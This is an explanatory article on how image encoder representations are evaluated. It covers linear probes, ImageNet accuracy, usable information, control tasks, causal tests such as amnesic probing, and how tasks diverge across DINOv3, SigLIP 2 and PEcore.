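# What classification accuracy hides about image representations, and what decoding them into images shows

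## What a representation is and how it is usually scored

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into numbers, called the image's representation or embedding. Other software then uses the embedding instead of the pixels for tasks such as naming an animal, outlining a road in an aerial photograph or steering a robot. Researchers usually judge an encoder by how often a very simple classifier, given only the embedding, names the main object correctly.

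In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) built an image generator that turns embeddings back into pictures, and argued that relying on classification alone can limit our view of what a representation retains. An embedding that yields the right class may also contain the background, pose and colours, or none of them, and the class score can be the same.

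### Encoders and embeddings

The size of an embedding depends on the encoder. A ResNet-50, for years the standard network in such experiments, outputs 2,048 numbers per image. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a far larger encoder from Meta, with 6.7 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and outputs 4,096 numbers for each patch, plus another 4,096 that summarise the whole image. This summary vector is called the CLS token, short for "class".

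A 256 by 256 pixel image has 196,608 colour values. DINOv3's summary vector for that image has 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer. Its grid of patch vectors has about a million numbers, roughly five times as many as the image. A score computed from the summary vector does not test the information in the grid.

### Training without labels

Many encoders learn from labels: people sort the training images into classes, and the network learns to predict the class. Self-supervised learning does without the labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a method called SimCLR whose recipe is short. Take a batch of N photographs (4,096 by default) and make two altered copies of each, by cropping a random part, distorting the colours and blurring. Pass all 2N copies through the network. For each copy, the network has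 to pick out the other copy of the same photograph among the remaining 2N − 1. If copies i and j come from one photograph and the network's outputs for them are $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss that training reduces is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two output vectors and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the two copies' outputs point the same way and the outputs for other photographs point elsewhere.

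The random alterations are called augmentations, and the choice of augmentations strongly affects what the network learns. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network could match them by colour alone and learn little else. Chen and colleagues conjectured that distorting the colours prevents this. The distortion also encourages the network to give the same output whatever the colours are. A representation that stays the same when a given property of the input changes is called invariant to that property.

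Other encoders train differently. Masked autoencoders (MAE) fill in hidden parts of an image, and CLIP and its successors match images to captions.

### Backbone and projector

SimCLR has two parts. The backbone turns the image into a vector h, and a small network called the projector turns h into the vector z, on which the loss acts. After training, researchers discard the projector and keep h, even though z is the vector that training pushed towards invariance, because h gives higher classification accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a difference of more than 10 percentage points, and *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reports gaps of up to about 30 points for self-supervised methods. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) still describes discarding the projector as typical.

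Chen and colleagues tested their suspicion that the projector removes information. In one version of training, they added quarter-turn rotations to the augmentations. They then trained small networks to predict which of the four rotations an image had undergone, using either z, the projector's output, or h, the layer just beneath it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The networks were right 67.6% of the time from h and 25.6% from z. The projector had therefore removed almost all the information about orientation that such networks could recover from h.

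The statement "the encoder is invariant to rotation" is therefore incomplete without specifying the layer. The best layer for reading out a property also depends on the property. *Guillotine Regularization* includes an experiment on rendered scenes, each showing a 3D object under a coloured spotlight. The object's rotation was easiest to read from the fourth block of a SimCLR backbone, and the spotlight's hue from the third.

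### The linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on a frozen representation to predict a chosen property. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced this sense of "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

1. Freeze the encoder, so that its weights no longer change. Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, explain why this is crucial: if the encoder kept training on the new task, nobody could tell whether the original embedding had held the information or the extra training had put it there.
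2. Run every labelled image through the encoder and store one vector for each. Where the encoder outputs a grid, someone has to decide how to get one vector from it. *CODI* (2026) takes the CLS token. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) discards the CLS token and averages the patches. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) tries both and puts the higher score in its main table.
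3. Fit a linear classifier to the stored vectors. It computes one score per class, Wh + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting adjusts W and b until the correct classes get as much probability as possible.
4. Report the share of held-out images, ones that played no part in the fitting, for which the top-scoring class is the right one. This is top-1 accuracy.

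For DINOv3's summary vector and 1,000 classes, W and b contain about 4.1 million numbers, compared with 6.7 billion in the encoder. The fitting problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the search cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. Laboratories still differ in the details, so scores from different papers are not precisely comparable. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trains one probe on just 50 images per class, using a tenth of them to choose how strongly to penalise large weights before a final fit on all 50,000. Siméoni and colleagues choose their probe's settings on the same ImageNet validation images whose accuracy they report, so those images are not strictly held out, though they also test the chosen classifier on several other datasets.

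The classifier is linear on purpose, because a powerful one could do much of the recognising itself. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) argues that a linear classifier has so little power that its success depends heavily on the representation.

Papers often report two other scores alongside the probe's. One is nearest-neighbour scoring, which requires no fitting. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) takes each test image's class from the 10 training images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The result can differ greatly from the probe's. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a masked autoencoder whose frozen embeddings scored 31.4% by nearest neighbours and 60.3% by linear probe, while a DINOv3-style network of the same size scored 82.2% and 83.4%. A likely reason is that a probe can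 give weight to the few directions in the embedding that separate the classes, while cosine similarity depends on all of them.

Fine-tuning retrains the whole encoder together with the classifier. This usually raises accuracy, but the score is then a much weaker measure of the original embedding. On a dataset of car models, Chen and colleagues' largest SimCLR network scored 60.0% with a linear probe and 92.1% after fine-tuning. The same architecture, trained on the cars from random starting weights, reached 91.3%, so pretraining added only 0.8 percentage points to the fine-tuned score.

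### Why ImageNet became the yardstick

"ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. It gained prestige in 2012, when AlexNet, a deep convolutional network, beat all earlier methods on it. Features learned from ImageNet soon proved useful for other tasks.

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 other image-classification datasets and found that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicted accuracy on them. The correlation was r = 0.99 with the networks frozen and 0.96 with fine-tuning. This evidence is limited to classification tasks and to networks that had learned from ImageNet's labels. Even within those limits, the frozen result was fragile, because common training tricks that slightly raised ImageNet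 accuracy made the features much worse for transfer.

Self-supervised learning also needed a common test, because the training loss of a network that colours in grey photographs can't be compared with that of a network that matches image crops. *Probing the State of the Art* (Resnick, Zhan and Bruna, 2019) gives this as the reason the field settled on a few measurements based on linear probes, which it considers insufficient. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) argues for replacing ImageNet linear-probe accuracy, but still calls it the default proxy for the quality of a visual representation.

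SimCLR's best linear-probe score in 2020 was 76.5%. The leading scores are now higher and close together. In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, DINOv3 scores 88.4%, and two encoders trained on captioned images, SigLIP 2 and PEcore, score 89.1% and 89.3%. A gap of less than one point is a weak basis for choosing between encoders trained so differently.

### Three questions behind one score

A probe's accuracy can be taken to mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the embedding contains the information, so someone with unlimited time and skill could recover the property from it. The second is that the property is easy to read out, for instance with a linear classifier. The third is that the model uses the property, so changing it would change what the model goes on to compute.

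Information can be present in a representation without being easy to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a page of raw hexadecimal code. They observe that only the photograph would help a person escape in time, even though the code holds more information. They found the same pattern in a trained ResNet-50. A probe placed after the first block of layers got the ImageNet class wrong 94% of the time, while one placed after the last block got it wrong only 31% of the time. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, so the error fell because the class became easier to read with depth.

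A probe is separate from the network it tests, and Alain and Bengio made sure that theirs never influenced the network. Because of this separation, a probe can't show whether the network's later layers use the information it finds. In SimCLR, for example, a probe on the backbone would find information about how an image was rotated, but the projector, the next part of the network, removes nearly all of it.

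### Four images and three encoders

Suppose there are only four images, all equally likely: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. Telling them apart takes 2 bits, one for shape (0 for circle, 1 for square) and one for colour (0 for red, 1 for blue). Encoder A outputs the shape bit. Encoder B outputs both bits. Encoder C outputs the colour bit and the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

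| Image | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Red square | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

A linear probe for shape scores 100% on both A and B, because the first number in each gives the shape. The scores are the same even though A holds 1 bit and B holds 2. A probe for colour reveals the difference, scoring 100% on B and 50% on A, which is no better than guessing. But someone has to think of testing for colour and have colour labels to do it.

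C also holds 2 bits, since all four images get different codes, and the exclusive-or of its two numbers gives the shape exactly. But no linear classifier can get the shape right for more than 75% of the images. The four codes are the corners of a square, with the two circle images on one diagonal and the two square images on the other. A linear classifier outputs "square" when $w_1a + w_2b + t$ is above zero, where a and b are the two numbers in the code. Getting both squares right requires $w_1 + t > 0$ and $w_2 + t > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2t > 0$. Getting both circles right requires $t \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + t \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2t \le 0$. These two sums contradict each other, so every linear classifier gets at least one of the four images wrong. The rule "square if a + b is above one half" gets only the blue circle wrong, so 75% is achievable.

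The usual fitting procedure does even worse. By symmetry, the weights that minimise the standard loss on C are all zero, so the probe gives each image a 50% chance of being a square. A researcher would see chance performance and might well conclude that C had discarded shape information. But a classifier with one hidden layer can score 100%, and so can nearest-neighbour scoring if the labelled set contains copies of all four images. Milder versions of this occur in real encoders. When Rashtchian and colleagues probed frozen embeddings for blur, noise and other alterations, a small network with one hidden layer detected them more accurately than a linear probe.

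If encoder B feeds a final layer that outputs only B's first number, a colour probe on B still scores 100%, even though changing the colour of every shape would not change the system's output. To discover that colour has no effect on the output, one has to change the colour and compare the outputs.

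## Theory: what a probe's accuracy can and cannot establish

A probe's accuracy on held-out images does prove one thing: the embedding carries at least a certain amount of information about the labelled property. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the accuracy into bits. With K equally common classes and accuracy a, the mutual information between the class Y and the embedding Z satisfies

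$$I(Y;Z) \ge \log_2 K - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2(K-1)$$

where $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so knowing the class is worth 9.97 bits. DINOv3's 88.4% guarantees at least 8.3 bits and SimCLR's 76.5% at least 6.8. A perfect score would guarantee 9.97 bits and no more, whereas DINOv3's summary vector occupies 65,536 bits if each number takes 16.

A probe's accuracy guarantees that an embedding carries information about other properties only as far as the class predicts them. If a probe can read "polar bear" from an embedding, we can make a good guess that the animal is white, but the label doesn't tell us which way it is facing. Real encoders with equal ImageNet accuracy can rank differently on other tasks, as encoders A and B differed on colour in the four-image example.

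### Why low accuracy does not prove absence

Encoder C held the shape exactly, yet a linear probe fitted in the usual way stayed at chance. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a quantity that accounts for this. Choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and find the lowest average log loss that any of them can reach when predicting Y from Z:

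$$H_V(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[Z](Y)\big]$$

The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction that V allows without Z:

$$I_V(Z\to Y)=H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_V(Y\mid Z)$$

If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it equals the total variance of Y times R², the share of that variance explained. For class labels, the linearly usable information can't exceed the total. A linear classifier's offsets already let it match the class frequencies without using Z, so a larger family can only lower the loss of predictions that use Z. Encoder C carries 1 bit of information about shape, and none of it is linearly usable.

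Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted, encrypted messages that contain the enemy's plans. Someone with unlimited computing power could read the plans in the encrypted messages, but for anyone else the messages hold almost no usable information until somebody decrypts them. Decryption greatly increases the usable information without adding to the total. The layers of a trained network do something similar, which is why the ImageNet class became easier to read with depth in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50.

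Even simple averaging can hide information from a probe, because it can destroy a pattern spread over the grid of image patches. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes probes on 14 frozen image encoders, each trained on the average of an image's patch vectors, and compares every score with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. It rightly describes results near that baseline as limited recovery by these particular probes, "not necessarily absent information".

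A probe's accuracy also depends on where it is attached. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares several places inside the final layer of transformers with 307 million weights. For one model, moving the probe from the layer's output to an activation inside the layer raised mean accuracy over 18 datasets from 66.0% to 68.2%, and accuracy on one dataset from 73.2% to 80.5%.

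### The case for a weak probe

A stronger probe can find information that a linear probe misses, but its high accuracy may be due to the probe rather than the encoder. For example, a deep network that takes in pixels and outputs ImageNet classes is formally a probe on the pixels, and its accuracy is no evidence about any encoder. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

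Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure the problem. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, from 45 tags, using the vector that the language model ELMo outputs for that word in its sentence. For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

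A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was just 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it could memorise far more of the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

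The control also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

That explanation shows a weakness in control tasks. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the control task easy, and the score no longer measures the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a different kind of probe, which reached 74.48% on the control task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

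Researchers still use control tasks, and they assign the random labels according to the shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, gives one random label to all hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because position partly predicts the real label.

Linear probes are a fairly good choice because they take little compute to train and are too weak to do much of the recognising themselves. The fitting problem is convex, so two laboratories that use the same vectors and the same penalty on large weights should get practically the same score. Many users attach only a small layer to an encoder, so linear readability is close to what they want to know. But linear probes are only relatively weak. Their 71.2% accuracy on meaningless tags is far above chance, and they become more powerful as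 the embedding gets longer.

### High accuracy without learning

Even a probe too weak to solve a task can score well on a network that has learned nothing. In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that probes on the random, untrained layers of a small network reduced the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

For this reason, careful studies run the same probe on a copy of the encoder with random weights. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, did this with a vision transformer trained only to classify images. When the probe had to find the patches that contain an object boundary, its average precision was 0.83 on the trained network and about 0.60 on the untrained copy. A random ranking would score about 0.34, so the untrained copy accounts for roughly half of the gain over chance. When the probe had to estimate each patch's distance from the camera, its mean error was 0.88 metres with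 trained weights and about 1.07 metres with random ones. Sanghavi suggests that the untrained copy did well on distance because the floor in an indoor photograph is usually closer than the ceiling, so a patch's position already predicts its distance.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. Its proposition builds on earlier work on random features.

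1. Take an endless supply of random features ψ(x), for instance cosine waves with random frequencies and phases, none larger than K in size.
2. Suppose that the property z(x) is a weighted average over all of them, with weights β whose mean square is at most R². Smooth properties need only a small R, and jagged ones need a large R or can't be written this way at all.
3. Draw d features at random and form $\hat z(x)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_i \beta_i\,\psi_i(x)$. This is a linear readout of the d features.
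4. Each term has z(x) as its expected value, so the expected squared error of the average is at most $K^2R^2/d$. For k properties together it is at most $kK^2R^2/d$.
5. It follows that $d \ge kK^2R^2/(\epsilon\delta)$ features are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

No step involves training. With enough random features, almost any sufficiently smooth property has an accurate linear readout. The proposition shows that good weights exist, but not that a few thousand labelled images are enough to find them. For a property such as a dog's breed, the required d could also be astronomically large. We need experiments to determine whether the 768 or 4,096 numbers in a real embedding are enough.

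Kutluozen and colleagues tested it on SVG-World, a set of drawn scenes in which four people and two animals stand at randomly chosen positions. The set has 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Western. Linear probes predicted the 12 numbers that give the positions. Their R² was 0.91 with DINOv3-B, a much smaller relative of the largest DINOv3 model, and 0.66 with the same architecture and random weights. So training improved the predictions, mostly for the small animals.

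The size of the gap depended on how the probe was fitted. With one fixed penalty on large weights, the random network's R² was 0.33 instead of 0.66, because its features vary far less and the same penalty constrains the probe more. That penalty would have made training look much more important than it was. A linear probe on the raw pixels, shrunk to 32 by 32, had the best score in the comparison, 0.995, without any encoder.

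### The linear world model and its three tests

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a stricter standard. People who find a property with a linear probe often conclude that the encoder organises its images along that property. For this to be true, they argue, the property should account for most of the variation in the embedding. They call an encoder f a linear world model of the properties z if

$$f(x)=W\tilde z(x)+\mu+\varepsilon(x),\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,\tilde z^{\top}\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon\|^2\le\sigma^2\|W\|_F^2$$

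Here $\tilde z$ stands for the properties rescaled to be uncorrelated with unit variance, μ is a constant, and ε is everything in the embedding that is not a linear function of the properties. σ² limits how large this remainder may be relative to the part that the properties explain. If σ² is zero, the embedding is just a stretched and rotated copy of the properties. If σ² is large, the embedding can be a rich set of features in which the properties are readable but account for little of the variation.

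Three tests distinguish these cases. Reverse prediction turns the probe around and predicts the embedding from the properties:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-W_{\mathrm{rev}}\,z(x)-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

where $W_{\mathrm{rev}}$ and μ now come from a least-squares fit. The result is the share of the embedding's variance that the properties explain linearly. Suppose an embedding consists of two properties plus 98 unrelated numbers of the same variance. The ordinary, forward R² is 1, since a probe can simply pick out the two properties, but the reverse R² is 0.02.

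For r independent properties, spectral concentration takes the embedding's r leading principal components, which are the directions in which it varies most. It rescales them to equal variance and averages the fraction of each one's variance that a linear function of the properties explains. The transfer test trains a probe under one condition, such as underwater scenes, and applies it under another.

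Reverse prediction separates the encoders of the four-image example, here with shape as the property:

| Encoder | Bits about shape | Bits usable by a linear probe | Reverse R² from shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (shape) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (shape and colour) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C (colour and exclusive-or) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A shape probe cannot distinguish A from B, but B's reverse R² of 0.5 shows that half of B's variance comes from something other than shape. We can't tell from this score that the other source is colour. C's score of zero shows a limitation of the measure, because C does contain the shape but encodes it nonlinearly.

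Kutluozen and colleagues first tried the tests in a simulation where they knew the answer. They drew two numbers at random, passed them through 256 random cosine waves, and fed the result to a small network with 1,024 outputs. They either left the network's weights random or trained it so that a linear readout would recover the two numbers, with or without a penalty on large weights. The forward R², which an ordinary probe measures, was approximately 1 in every case, so it did not distinguish the networks. The reverse R² was 0.99 for the network trained with the penalty, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the random one. Spectral concentration separated the networks less clearly at this size, since the random network scored 0.71.

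They then applied the tests to six vision transformers on SVG-World. Each cell below gives the score with trained weights, then with random weights. The last column is the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe is tested on the other visual style.

| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3-S | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.257 / 0.023 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
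| DINOv3-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.188 / 0.023 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.169 / 0.024 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.224 / 0.028 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.186 / 0.020 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.174 / 0.020 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

The forward score understates the effect of training, which raises the reverse R² about sevenfold to elevenfold. No encoder comes near a reverse R² of 1, partly because 12 properties can explain at most 12 directions of an embedding that varies in many more. The six encoders reach between 26% and 38% of the maximum possible under that limit. The largest of the three DINOv3 models has a better forward score than the smallest but a lower reverse score, as one would expect if larger encoders hold more information besides the positions. CLIP's transfer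 score is hardly better than that of its random copy.

These tests can mislead, just as the probe can. On 3D Shapes, a set of images of single objects against plain backgrounds, DINOv3-B had a reverse R² of 0.11 and its random copy 0.67. Simple properties such as size and colour account for most of the variation in the raw pixels, which score 0.84, so an encoder that stays close to its input scores well without learning anything. For two of the six pairs of encoder and benchmark tested, how the team coded the properties as numbers determined whether the trained or the random network scored higher. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat high scores as necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model of the chosen properties. A low score is also not a defect in a general-purpose encoder, since there is good reason for it to represent more than 12 positions.

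### Decodable and used

Even when training has made a property readable from a representation, the model may not use that property in what it does next. The direct test is to remove the property and see how the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to find a property, projected the classifier's directions out of the representation, and repeated this until linear classifiers did essentially no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from what remained.

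A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Removing that information didn't harm word prediction, whose accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When the words to be predicted were hidden, as in BERT's training, the removal lowered accuracy by less than one point. Detailed part-of-speech tags were about as easy to decode, at 89.5%, but removing them reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%.

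Elazar and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random directions to check whether deletion alone caused the damage. For the part-of-speech tags, random deletion left accuracy at 56.5%, so much of the loss was specific to the tags. For grammatical relations, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much damage, so there is weaker evidence that the loss was specific to those relations. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage, though six points are few for a correlation.

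*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares language models trained on tasks that require a property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that do not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

An intervention has to be judged by its effect on the model's own output. When Sanghavi removed the single direction used by the depth probe from the vision transformer, the probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, compared with less than 1% for most random directions. The error had to rise, because a linear probe outputs the same depth for every patch once its direction is gone. The result therefore doesn't show whether the transformer needs depth to classify an image.

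In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black shapes on a blank grid, then used activation patching to test which internal states affect its output. They ran the network on two images with different counts, copied part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing an object, but copying that patch's state did not change the answer. This is unavoidable at the last layer's output, because the classifier takes its answer from the CLS token. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the same patches, yet copying the state of one of them flipped the answer. Ranking these layers by probe accuracy would therefore have put them in the wrong order of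 importance. The evidence comes from one small network and 20 pairs of very simple images, but it shows that probe accuracy can either overstate or understate how much a patch's state affects the answer.

The distinction matters in practice for vision-language models, which feed an image encoder's output into a language model. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that probes recovered the positions of objects in charts with 100% accuracy from the image encoders of three such models, but less accurately from the language models that receive the encoders' output. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong answers about an object's colour, material or shape. It estimates that the evidence for the right answer was present inside the model in 84% of one system's errors and 70% of another's.

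A probe can report evidence that isn't there, so they also derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. These bounds assume that such false alarms are no more common where evidence is truly missing than on images altered to make it harder to see. When they increased the model's attention to the relevant object, the share of errors corrected was twice as large where the probe had found evidence as where it had not, which supports their interpretation.

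Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, goes further and concludes that such evidence has no causal effect on the answer. In three vision-language models, the middle layers favoured the right answer in 68% to 91% of errors on yes-or-no questions, but copying in states from other images almost never corrected the output. The experiment is weaker than it looks because each copied state came from an image for which the model's wrong answer would have been right. Even a copied state that influenced the output would therefore be expected to leave the error in place.

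## Comparisons across tasks: equal accuracy, different abilities

DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and PEcore score within a point of one another on ImageNet, but their scores were far apart when Siméoni and colleagues tested the same frozen encoders on other tasks.

| Task (dataset) | Measure | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | PEcore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming the main object (ImageNet) | accuracy, % | 88.4 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
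| Labelling every pixel (ADE20k) | mIoU, % | 55.9 | 42.7 | 38.9 |
| Estimating distance indoors (NYUv2) | error, lower is better | 0.309 | 0.494 | 0.590 |
| Matching points across two views of an object (NAVI) | recall, % | 64.4 | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| Following objects through a video (DAVIS) | overlap and contour score, % | 83.3 | 62.9 | 49.8 |
| Finding photographs of the same landmark (Oxford) | average precision, % | 60.7 | 25.1 | 32.7 |

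The pixel-labelling score, mIoU, is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. To predict pixel labels and distances, the team trained a linear layer on the patch vectors. For point matching and video tracking, they trained nothing and paired each patch with the patches in the other picture whose vectors had the highest cosine similarity to its own.

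The landmark test and the ImageNet probe both use the CLS token, so the differences between encoders aren't only due to using summary vectors for some tests and patch grids for others. Part of the landmark gap may still come from the readout, since that test ranks photographs by cosine similarity instead of using a probe. The patch tests all used the final layer, which may not be best for every encoder. A stronger readout also brings the encoders closer together. The three scored within about a point of each other on the Kinetics-400 dataset when a four-layer transformer was trained on the patch vectors to classify videos.

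### Patch features that worsen while accuracy improves

The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions within a single training run. DINOv3's training combines an image-level loss, which trains the network to give different crops of a photograph similar summaries, with a patch-level loss called iBOT, which trains it to predict representations of hidden patches. Siméoni and colleagues tracked two linear classifiers while training two networks, one with about a billion weights and the other with 6.7 billion. One classifier predicted the ImageNet class from the CLS token, and the other labelled pixels from the patch vectors. In both networks, ImageNet accuracy rose throughout, while the pixel-labelling score began to fall after about 200,000 iterations. In the larger network, that score ended below its early level.

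Similarity maps suggest why. After 200,000 iterations, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, well-localised region around it. By 600,000, many unrelated patches were also highly similar to it. Patch vectors had also moved closer to the CLS token, making them less specific to their own part of the image.

The remedy is called Gram anchoring. Let $X_S$ be the table of patch vectors from the network in training, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same table from an earlier checkpoint whose patch features were still good. The product $XX^\top$ lists the cosine similarity of every pair of patches, and the added loss is

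$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Gram}}=\big\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\big\|_F^2$$

This loss constrains only the pattern of similarities, so the vectors can keep changing. The team switched it on after a million iterations, and the patch-based scores improved within the next 10,000.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k mIoU | NYUv2 error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
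| Anchored to the 200,000-iteration checkpoint | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Same, with the anchor's input at double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Of these three networks, the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy had the worst patch features. Anchoring to the checkpoint from a million iterations was harmful, as expected if its patch features had already deteriorated. Other groups have adopted Gram anchoring. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, adds 20,000 steps of it to training, using a checkpoint from before its patch features began to degrade as the anchor.

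A network can improve at pixel labelling while getting worse at other tasks. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained networks of four sizes with and without the iBOT loss, keeping the other settings the same. The loss improved classification, pixel labelling and object detection at every size, but it often harmed tasks that depend on fine local detail, such as recognising altered copies of an image. Video tracking got worse in the two smaller networks and slightly better in the two larger ones.

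To find out what had changed, they devised two tests that need no human labels. One fits a linear decoder that predicts a patch's average colour, edge directions, texture and other pixel statistics from its vector. The other crops an image and checks whether patches in the crop can be matched to their locations in the full image. In the smaller networks, iBOT made matching worse but left the pixel statistics about as easy to decode as before. In the larger ones, matching stayed as good or improved, but all six groups of pixel statistics became harder to decode from the last layer. That information may still be there in a form that a linear decoder can't read. Pixel labels miss such differences because, when one label covers a whole building, an encoder gets no credit for telling the windows apart.

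### Masked autoencoders and attentive probes

Changing the readout can reverse a ranking even when the task stays the same. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of each image's patches and trained a network to reconstruct the missing pixels. Their large vision transformer scored 73.5% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. The decoder, which reconstructs the pixels, is discarded after training. Deepening it from one block to eight raised the linear score from 65.5% to 73.5%, but the fine-tuned score only from 84.8% to 84.9%. The researchers explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. In their account, a deep decoder handles that specialised processing so the encoder doesn't have to, while fine-tuning can adapt the encoder's last layers to recognition even when the decoder is shallow.

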